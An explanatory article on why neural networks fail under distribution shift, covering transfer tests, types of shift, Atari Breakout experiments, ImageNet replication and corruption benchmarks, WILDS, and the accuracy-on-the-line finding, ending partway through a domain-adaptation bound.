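# Why neural networks fail on situations unlike their training data

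## What is a transfer test, and what does it mean for a model to be brittle?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech, steer cars and guide robot arms. They often do these jobs very well on material that resembles their training examples and much worse on material that doesn't, sometimes even when a person would hardly notice the difference. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. They measure its effect with transfer tests, in which they run a trained network, with its weights unchanged, on cases that differ from the training data in some chosen way.

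### Fitting a network and checking the fit

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) uses a common teaching example, a network that learns to recognize handwritten digits. The network takes in the pixels of an image and passes them through layers of "hidden" units to ten output units, one per digit. At first the outputs are close to random. A loss function gives each answer a number, which is higher for worse answers. Back-propagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the examples, the network maps most of the training images to the right digit. DeepMind's Atari game players, published in 2015, work similarly but map screen pixels to joystick positions.

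Training only minimizes loss on the examples. Any mapping with low loss meets that objective, even if it relies on cues a person would consider irrelevant.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the finished network on those. They almost always pick this held-out set at random from the same collection as the training set (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*).

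That habit is justified if every example, whether in training, testing or use, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". If it holds, the held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, and its precision is easy to calculate. For a network that errs about 1.4% of the time, 10,000 held-out examples give a standard error of roughly 0.12 percentage points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption" and observes that developers often make it for machines that will work in an open world.

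### Two distributions and two risks

Write $P$ for the training distribution, meaning the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that supplied the training examples. Write $Q$ for the deployment distribution, the mix that the network meets in use. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the right answer, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. The risk of $f$ is its average loss, and it has a separate value under each distribution:

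$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)] \qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. A held-out set from the same source as the training data estimates $R_P$, but the person relying on the network cares about $R_Q$. When $P$ and $Q$ differ, a good estimate of $R_P$ is not direct evidence about $R_Q$, and bounding the gap between them requires an assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

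The gap can be large even if nothing strange happens. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of common cases and on 40% of rare ones, say people pushing bicycles across a dark road. (The figures are invented.) In training, 1% of cases are rare. Out of 10,000 held-out cases, then, 9,900 are common and produce 99 errors, while 100 are rare and produce 40. The total is 139 errors, or 1.4%. Now the same detector goes to work somewhere half the cases are rare:

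$$0.5\times 1\% + 0.5\times 40\% = 20.5\%$$

No weight has moved. The error rate has gone up almost fifteenfold because the mix changed.

The overall error rate also doesn't show how badly the detector does on rare cases. A detector that got every rare case wrong would still have an error rate of only 1.99% on the original held-out set, and many developers would ship either detector. Scoring the rare group separately would reveal the problem, although with only 100 examples the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Somebody would also have to think of that group in advance. And if a kind of case has zero frequency under $P$, no held-out set from $P$ will contain it, however large the set is.

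### Kinds of shift

The standard vocabulary comes from factoring the joint distribution of inputs and answers as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ describes which answer is right given that input.

In a **covariate shift**, the first factor changes and the second stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. They also list less obvious causes: a camera that has started to blur, a worn sensor mounting that now vibrates, more fog than the designers planned for, and a software module that supplies Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit. Sampling bias is another cause, since some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record in the right proportion.

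In **label shift**, the frequencies of the answers change, but the inputs belonging to each answer look the same as before. For example, a sorting robot might train on equal numbers of bottles and cans, then move to a depot where the items look the same but nine in ten are cans. If bottles and cans are equally likely to produce a certain blurry silhouette, the network may have learned to guess between them with equal probability. In the depot, it will still be wrong about half of the items with that silhouette, while guessing "can" every time would be wrong about only one in ten.

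**Concept shift** means that the right answer for a given input changes. If a city bans right turns on a red light, the camera image at the junction stays the same but the correct action changes. Similarly, if a grasping robot's finger pads are changed, an object can slip from a grip that used to hold it, even though the picture and the planned grip are the same. Training on more of the old pictures won't fix this, because they are labeled with the old answers.

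The pedestrian detector suffered a **subpopulation shift**. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets for shifts that occur in real applications, defines this as a change in the proportions of domains, such as regions, hospitals or groups of people, when every test domain also appeared in training. An example is a driving system that trains mostly on motorways, with some town centres, and is then used in town centres. *WILDS* typically scores such cases by the error in the worst domain. This makes sense because the worst-group figure in the arithmetic above stays at 40% whatever the mix. If none of the test domains appeared in training, as with data from a new hospital, *WILDS* calls the problem domain generalization.

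These categories overlap, and writers define them differently. The pedestrian example is a covariate shift as well as a subpopulation shift, because the rare cases look different but their right answers have not changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" only for new classes that appear at test time, not for old inputs whose right answers have changed.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift, a change in $P(y\mid x)$, breaks down when the training and target data do not cover the same inputs. If an input never occurs in training, there is no training $P(y\mid x)$ to compare with. A car built for European roads is in roughly this position when it meets a Chinese traffic sign (an example from Hodge and colleagues).

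Hodge and colleagues compare that car with one that meets a *European* sign that appeared in only a few training images. The second car is still inside its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, but its network has learned almost nothing about the sign. A vehicle can therefore stay within its approved conditions and still meet situations outside its training distribution.

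### What counts as a transfer test

A transfer test measures how a trained model performs, without further training, on cases that differ from its training data in a chosen way while the task stays the same. Marcus uses the term in this sense. The more common term in machine-learning papers is out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation. Lohn found in 2020 that the terminology was unsettled, with papers using "OOD robustness," "OOD generalization" and "robustness to distributional shift," and some reporting such tests without naming them.

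The word "transfer" comes from psychology. Schools once justified teaching Latin and mathematics by claiming that these subjects trained general mental faculties, which pupils would apply everywhere. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth disputed this in 1901, proposing that practice in one situation helps in another only to the extent that the two share elements. Researchers use transfer tests to study much the same question in neural networks, namely which elements of the training situation a network's performance depended on.

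Unlike a transfer test, *transfer learning* involves further training. Engineers train an existing network on a new task, hoping that it will need fewer examples than a network trained from scratch. A network can fail a transfer test completely and still be a useful starting point for transfer learning. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, accordingly separates zero-shot use (no extra training or examples) from fine-tuning on the target game. It also treats changes of map, mode and game as separate tests.

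Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a network err, usually by changes too small to see. Lohn counts them as a subset of out-of-distribution inputs, which seems right, but they are unusual because an attacker searches for the change that hurts a particular network most, and searches again after its developers patch it. Natural changes such as snowfall, Lohn remarks, do not adapt to the classifier in this way. The two problems can also call for different guarantees. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a proof of robustness may rest on a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can alter) that natural shift does not imply.

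Everything else about the test has to stay fixed, which is harder than it sounds. The games survey reports an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, played the same 100 generated minigames twice. It passed 9.0% of them in real time and 75.0% when the game paused for it. If a test changed both the maps and the timing, we couldn't tell which change had lowered the score.

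### The Breakout experiment

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious AI used the game for a transfer test in *Schema Networks* (2017). Marcus cited the test the following year as evidence against deep learning. The team trained networks with A3C, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the points it earns rather than from labelled answers. In A3C, several copies of the network play in parallel. Part of the network predicts the score to come, and training makes an action more likely when it earns more points than predicted.

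The team stopped training after 200,000 frames of ordinary Breakout and then changed the game. In one variant, the paddle sat a few pixels higher. In another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. A third replaced the bricks with a block that jumped to a new place each time the ball hit it, and a fourth had no bricks, only three balls to keep in the air. The physics stayed the same throughout. The team compared the results with those of its own Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans with them.

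| Average score per episode | Standard game | Paddle moved up | Middle wall | Moving target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | not reported | 0.60 | 9.55 | 6.83 | −39.35 |
| A3C, image plus object information | not reported | 11.10 | 8.00 | 6.88 | −17.52 |
| Schema Network | 36.33 | 41.42 | 35.22 | 21.38 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network kept its score when the paddle was moved to a new position, while A3C scored almost nothing. Marcus concluded that A3C had never learned the concept of a wall or a paddle, and had only approximated one in a narrow set of circumstances.

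That may well be true, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to. A3C's score on the standard game is missing, so we can't tell whether its performance dropped on the variants or whether it also played ordinary Breakout badly. The team also didn't report results for A3C networks trained directly on the variants, which would have shown how well A3C could play them. They wrote that humans have no trouble with such changes but didn't test any. The Schema Network received a ready-made list of objects, while the plain A3C network received only pixels. However, the second A3C version also got object information, and the averaging favored A3C, since its scores came from the best two of five training runs and the Schema Network's came from all five. The scores varied so much between episodes (the 0.60 has a spread of about 20 points either way) that the gap between the two A3C versions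 is hard to interpret.

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained A3C on Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302. They then tested it on four versions with visual changes that don't affect play: a rectangle in the background, a square that moves now and then, some green lines, and some diagonals. With no further training, the network scored 3, 0, 2 and 0 respectively. A network trained from scratch on the rectangle version reliably passed 300, so that version was learnable. When they fine-tuned the original network on it instead, the network struggled to pass 200 in the same training time.

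Finally, they trained a second network to redraw each frame of a variant to look like ordinary Breakout, and fed the redrawn frames to the original player without changing its weights. It scored between 300 and 362 on all four variants. The player still had the skill it needed, but a few irrelevant lines on the screen had kept it from using that skill.

Neither team gave people the same test, but Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They also tried making the games easier. If a network does worse at crossing a road once all the cars have stopped, added difficulty can't explain the drop. Every type of agent they tried lost performance overall on a set of about 30 variants across 17 Atari games. They then gave about 130 people 15 games, each with one variant. The players did better on the variant in 13 games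 and worse in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

Those 15 variants were not a random sample, because the team chose ones on which most agents already did badly. The human players also had fifteen minutes on each variant and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not. IMPALA's average across the larger set of variants stayed above that of expert humans. So the contrast is real, though perhaps less stark than the paper's title suggests. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, confirmed that agents master such variants when they train on them, which again suggests that the problem was the training data.

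### Brittleness

Engineers call a material brittle if it holds firm up to some load and then snaps. Lohn similarly calls an AI system brittle if it works well within certain bounds but breaks easily outside them. The Breakout player whose score fell from 302 to 3 is a clear example.

Lohn doubts that "brittle" describes neural networks in general. He took a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, and damaged them in ten ways (such as blur, noise, darkening, and patches that hide part of the picture), at ten strengths each. He then tested five ordinary networks on them. He concludes that accuracy falls gradually, but his curves are mixed, and he acknowledges that some drop suddenly. Many small patches scattered like snow did more harm than one large patch covering the same area. He also cites speech recognition. On one set of clearly read text, the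 system Deep Speech 2 got 3.1% of words wrong, compared with 5.0% for human listeners. With real background noise, the rates were 21.6% and 11.8%. The system's accuracy dropped more than the listeners' did, but it still got most words right.

This disagreement comes partly from the kind of change. Blur gradually removes information and lowers people's accuracy too, whereas a rectangle behind the bricks removes nothing that a player needs. The tests also differ in design. Lohn could increase each kind of damage in steps and measure how quickly accuracy fell. The rectangle is either present or absent, so testing with it can't show whether performance drops suddenly or steeply but gradually. A tester needs to try several strengths of the same change to call a model brittle in the strict sense. A model can also be brittle to one kind of change and sturdy against another. In Lohn's experiment,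 two of the networks coped comparatively well with changes of brightness and two others with noise.

Lohn also objects to the first half of the definition, because what counts as "functions well within its bounds" depends on the application. In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers still misclassified more than one image in a hundred when the test data came from the same source as the training data. Lohn calculates that a component processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the most lenient failure rate in aviation software, one failure per thousand hours. The pedestrian detector's 1.4% error rate is several hundred thousand times higher than that standard allows, even without any shift in the data.

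## How are transfer tests built, and how do image classifiers do on them?

The Breakout test in *Schema Networks* lacked several of the comparisons needed to interpret it. Image classification has better transfer tests. Researchers have built them in several quite different ways, and some have run hundreds of networks through the same tests, so we can check which drops in accuracy are real.

### Designing the test

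A tester chooses a factor to change, such as the camera angle, the weather or the hospital that supplied the pictures. The list of classes, the labelling rules and the scoring should stay the same. If new annotators have a looser idea of what counts as a throne, a network's score on thrones may fall because of the labels rather than the network.

The new cases also have to be solvable. If fog is thick enough, for example, nobody can see a bus through it. A tester can check this by showing the same pictures to people, or by training a second network on data that includes the new conditions. If the second network does well on the pictures the first got wrong, the pictures contain enough information, and the first network failed because of what it learned.

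None of the test cases should appear in the training data, because a network may have memorised them. A tester can search for duplicates if the network was trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, but this is far harder if it was trained on much of the web. It is also unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for a network trained that broadly. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) deals with this ambiguity by using "in-distribution" only for the training set of the task itself, whatever other data a network saw earlier.

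Finally, a test needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference from luck. If a network gets a share $p$ of $n$ images right, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 72% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way. One of the video test sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) has only 1,109 images, which would make the interval three times as wide. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. If 10,000 tissue samples all come from one new hospital, they can give a good estimate of accuracy at that hospital but very little information about accuracy at hospitals in general.

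### Collecting the same data again

The smallest change a tester can make is to collect a new test set the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet's makers had gathered candidate photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid crowd workers to pick the ones that showed the right object. Recht's team searched Flickr again for photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave workers the same kind of page, with 48 candidate pictures and the definition of one class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share of them who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The team then drew ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the selection frequencies of the original test pictures, and removed wrong labels by hand. They called these 10,000 images ImageNetV2.

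Every network did worse on the new pictures. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Both drops are more than ten times the sampling error.

Another suspect was overuse of the old test set. Researchers had been tuning networks against the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, and might have ended up with networks that suited those pictures in particular. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones. A straight line fits the whole collection well:

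$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting that affected every network equally would not show up in this comparison. Their preferred explanation is that the new pictures come from a slightly different distribution, despite their care to match the old one.

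### Were the new pictures just harder?

The team had some direct evidence for this explanation. They assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set when they used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher when they used the most frequently selected pictures in each class. On ImageNetV2 itself, it was 11.8 points lower. Average accuracy on correctly labelled pictures from a single source can therefore vary by about 14 points, depending on how clear-cut the chosen pictures are.

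Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a subtle fault in the matching. They explain it with two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will show ten heads, the same record as a rigged coin. Similarly, with about ten workers per picture, some murky Flickr photographs got a high selection frequency by luck, and the matching paired them with ImageNet pictures whose high frequencies were mostly accurate.

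A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for Flickr, and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ for ImageNet. With $n$ workers per picture, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the "matched" set then has ImageNet's frequencies, and the rest has Flickr's. For ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, about 29% of the set is no clearer than unfiltered Flickr. This share shrinks with more workers but never reaches zero.

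Engstrom and colleagues showed each ImageNetV2 picture, and each of a sample of ImageNet pictures, to forty new workers. The average selection frequency was 80.7% for ImageNetV2 and 85.2% for ImageNet. The first measurement had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. Correcting for the difference accounted for all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy, so by this estimate roughly two thirds of the drop arose because the new pictures were less clear to the crowd workers.

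The ImageNetV2 pictures probably aren't harder for people in any stronger sense. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 about equally well. Recht and colleagues found something similar when they repeated their exercise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. People's average accuracy hardly changed on the new pictures that were hardest for the networks. Selection frequency may reflect a slight lack of clarity that a careful person can overcome, but this is a guess.

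Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, with no CIFAR-10 training, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set and a later reproduction of it. These networks had not been fitted to either set but still did worse on the reproduction, so part of the usual drop comes from harder pictures. The gap was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, so another part comes from fitting the original data too closely.

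Classifiers do lose accuracy on photographs like those in ImageNetV2, but only a few percentage points of the drop are evidence that networks fail on pictures as clear as the ones they already handle.

### Damage in measured steps

A tester can avoid most of this argument by keeping the same pictures and damaging them. The subject and label stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation pictures. The corruptions include sensor noise from poor light, motion blur, frost on the lens, fog, and the blocky artefacts of JPEG compression.

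Some corruptions do more harm than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the worst of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare each network with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, scored 76.7, with 57 on changes of brightness and 89 on the blur of frosted glass.

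On clean pictures, AlexNet got 43.5% wrong and ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong, so ResNet-50 made 45% fewer mistakes. On damaged pictures it made only about 23% fewer, so much of the progress on clean pictures did not carry over. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the increase in error that damage caused, they found hardly any improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five strengths, and a test for brittleness needs several, but its scoring formula adds the five error rates together. Two networks can therefore have the same score even if one fails gradually and the other suddenly, so anyone interested in brittleness in Lohn's sense has to look at the error rates separately. The evidence that people can solve the test is also fairly informal. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope easily with snow, blur and new Instagram filters, which is surely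 true, but that doesn't measure how well people do on the strongest corruptions.

The ImageNet-C paper also discourages training on the test's own corruptions. Vasiljevic and colleagues had already shown that training on one kind of blur was not enough to help with other kinds, so a network trained on ImageNet-C could score well without being more robust in general.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. They found that it was a weak predictor at best. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore mainly evidence that a network can handle blur, noise and similar changes.

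### Unusual angles and backgrounds

Photographs in ImageNet tend to show an object from a typical side in a typical place, so a network can label them correctly without being able to recognise the object in any other position. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues compare this problem to an experiment without controls. Their test set randomises the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and those classes contain 18,574 pictures. There is no matching training set, and the licence forbids researchers to fine-tune on the pictures, as *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) explains.

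Networks did 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. People generally have no trouble with its pictures, although a few are confusing, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019).

Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the comparison has an unintended difference: ImageNet pictures often show one isolated object, while ObjectNet scenes are cluttered. A classifier has to give the whole picture one name, so if a chair stands beside a table with a teapot on it, "teapot" is a reasonable answer. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) develops the point and proposes showing the networks only the part of the picture that contains the labelled object. The criticism is fair, and accounting for it makes the reported drop in accuracy smaller. But Taori and colleagues report that Borji still found a substantial drop after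 allowing for problems with the labels.

The headline figure also combines three changes. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues used computer graphics to isolate the effect of an object's position. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against plain grey. A network might fail on these pictures because they are artificial, so the team first rendered each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints. Inception-v3, a Google network with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet, got 83.23% of these right, so the graphics were not the main cause of its later failures.

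Next they turned each object to random angles and moved it to random positions in the frame. Inception-v3 now classified the median object correctly 3.09% of the time, which is the source of the claim that networks misclassify 97% of poses. Changing the lighting made little difference. In some cases, turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees caused an error.

The 97% depends heavily on what counts as a possible pose. The random positions ranged over 28 units of depth, whereas the ordinary views had the camera 4, 6 or 8 units away, and the correct answers clustered near the camera. Many of the failures therefore involve small, distant objects. Real cars also encounter far more upright buses than upside-down ones, so the figure doesn't estimate an error rate on the road. But distance can't explain all the failures, because ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, did far better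 across the range of poses. This suggests that the network had learned particular views of a bus, but not enough about its shape to recognise it from other angles.

Alcorn and colleagues note that people can recognise many of the misclassified renders. Testing people on the whole random sample would be more useful, because it would show how many of the distant buses people can identify.

### New hospitals, cameras and countries

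Showing a classifier buses at random angles is a good way to find weaknesses, but most users want to know whether a system will work in the next place they install it. The table gives results for four of the ten tasks in *WILDS*.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Ordinary score | Shifted score | Basis of the ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue samples | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Other samples from the training hospitals |
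| Name animals in camera-trap photos | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Other photos from the training cameras |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | A network trained partly on the later years |
| Find heads of wheat | New countries | Accuracy averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | A network trained partly on the new countries |

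(Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

The last column addresses the objection that the new pictures may be harder. If a network trained on European wheat does badly on North American wheat, the reason may be that wheat grows more densely in the American fields, which makes the heads hard for any network to tell apart. Comparing the American score with the European one would then exaggerate the effect of the shift. *WILDS* therefore recommends keeping the test pictures fixed and changing the training data. For wheat, the second network trained on a mixture that included pictures from the new countries. It scored 63.3 and the first scored 49.6, so at least 13.7 points of the shortfall came from the training data. The true figure could be higher because the second network had to fit both kinds of field and might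 have done better by specialising.

This comparison requires many labelled pictures from the new place, and often none can be spared. The ordinary scores for tumours and animals come from the old hospitals and cameras instead. That matters little for the cameras, because the ones used for training were chosen at random from 323. The tumour data come from only five hospitals, and the one held back for the test might have been unusual.

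The designers chose these data sets because accuracy dropped on them. They also examined real-world changes that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location in object recognition for driving, but left them out. The collection is therefore useful for studying failures, but not for estimating how common they are.

### Accuracy on the line

The scores so far are mostly from networks built between 2012 and 2021, and they can't be used to predict how well a vision model released in 2026 would do. The relation between scores on ordinary and shifted tests is more likely to hold for later models.

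Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models to study how ordinary accuracy relates to shifted accuracy. For each pair of distributions, they plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. The points usually fell close to a straight line, which accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

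The lines are straightest after both axes are rescaled. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so Miller and colleagues stretch the axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 97.7% into about 2.

They also offer a small mathematical model in which such a line has to appear. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a point in $d$ dimensions, scattered around the centre $y\mu$ with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier chooses a direction $\theta$ of length 1 and answers according to the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy under the training distribution $P$ is

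$$\text{acc}_P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Now let the distribution shift to $Q$. The centre becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

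The first term on the right is a straight line through the origin. The second scatters the models only slightly around that line, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. The typical size of $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.003 for $d=100{,}000$. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, every classifier that scores 95% under $P$ scores about 87.5% under $Q$, and every one that scores 80% under $P$ scores about 72% under $Q$.

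Real pictures are not round clouds of points, and Miller and colleagues do not claim they are. The derivation is useful mainly because it depends on two conditions. The shift must be unrelated to the classifier, and the spread must change by the same factor in every direction. If either condition fails, the line should become unreliable.

### Effective robustness

The line makes raw accuracy on shifted data a poor measure of robustness, since almost anything that improves ordinary accuracy will improve shifted accuracy too. Taori and colleagues correct for this. They fit the line to standard networks and read off $b(a)$, the shifted accuracy that a standard network with ordinary accuracy $a$ would have. The *effective robustness* of a network $f$ is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

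$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_Q(f)-b(\text{acc}_P(f))$$

As an example, take the ImageNetV2 line from above, $b(a)=1.11a-20.2$, and two invented networks. Network A scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 63.05%, so its effective robustness is about +3 points. Network B scores 80% and 68%. The line predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is −0.6. Network B is the better choice for classifying the new pictures, but whatever its developers did to improve it was no special help against the shift. (Taori and colleagues fit their lines on stretched axes, which changes the predictions slightly.)

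Few of the networks tested that had high ordinary accuracy were much above the line. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and others trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5, which are small gains compared with the 11-point drop. One network trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below the line. Still, more varied training data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and the much larger datasets of later years changed the results further.

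High effective robustness can also be misleading. In a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the line. But that training had greatly lowered their ordinary accuracy, and on the shifted frames, those built on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this second difference, which they call *relative robustness*, and say a useful method should improve both kinds of robustness.

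### Where the line breaks

Choosing test pictures with a particular network in mind can break the linear trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. When Taori and colleagues plotted their networks' accuracy on it, the trend bent near ResNet-50's level. Weaker networks scored close to chance, and accuracy climbed steeply among stronger ones.

Adding random noise to pictures also breaks it, and we can see why in the Gaussian model. Suppose two classifiers rely on different signals. The first uses a strong signal, with a distance of 2 between the class centre and the boundary and a spread of 1. The second uses a weaker signal that varies less, with a distance of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2. The ratio of distance to spread is 2 for both, so both score 97.7% on ordinary pictures. Adding noise with a spread of 1 in every direction reduces the first ratio to $2/\sqrt{1+1}\approx1.41$,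 which means 92% accuracy, and the second to $0.4/\sqrt{0.04+1}\approx0.39$, which means 65%.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. With noise of equal strength in every direction, the line accounted for 44% of the variation between models. When they reshaped the noise to vary in the same directions as the pictures, the figure rose to 93%.

The tumour task in *WILDS* is the most troubling exception because it is close to practical use. Models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Because some models reached 95% at the new hospital, harder images can't explain the low scores. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and evidently only some models stayed accurate despite the change. Samples from a single hospital are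 also similar, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together, which may add to the variation.

The slope can even turn negative, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this. They prove a lower bound on the error after the shift for linear classifiers under these conditions.

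In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different settings and got nearly identical ordinary accuracy but markedly different results on new data. The new data contained classes that were absent from training, so this tested transfer learning and was not a transfer test in the strict sense. They also examined 20 network designs from a public library that offers two sets of trained weights for each. The second set always has higher ImageNet accuracy, but for some designs the first set did better on the new data. For those designs, a developer who chose by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the weights that did worse on the new data.

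## Why does good performance in training guarantee so little elsewhere?

Any guarantee about a network's deployment risk, $R_Q$, requires an assumption about how the training and deployment distributions are related. Theorists have worked out how strong a guarantee several such assumptions give, and for neural networks most give a weaker one than an engineer would like.

### A bound on the error in a new place

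The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a product review is positive or negative. Let $\epsilon_P(h)$ and $\epsilon_Q(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ under the training and deployment distributions. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training could choose from, for example every possible setting of one network's weights. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

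$$\epsilon_Q(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error rate, which a held-out set estimates. The last one, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single classifier for both distributions:

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[\epsilon_P(h')+\epsilon_Q(h')\big]$$

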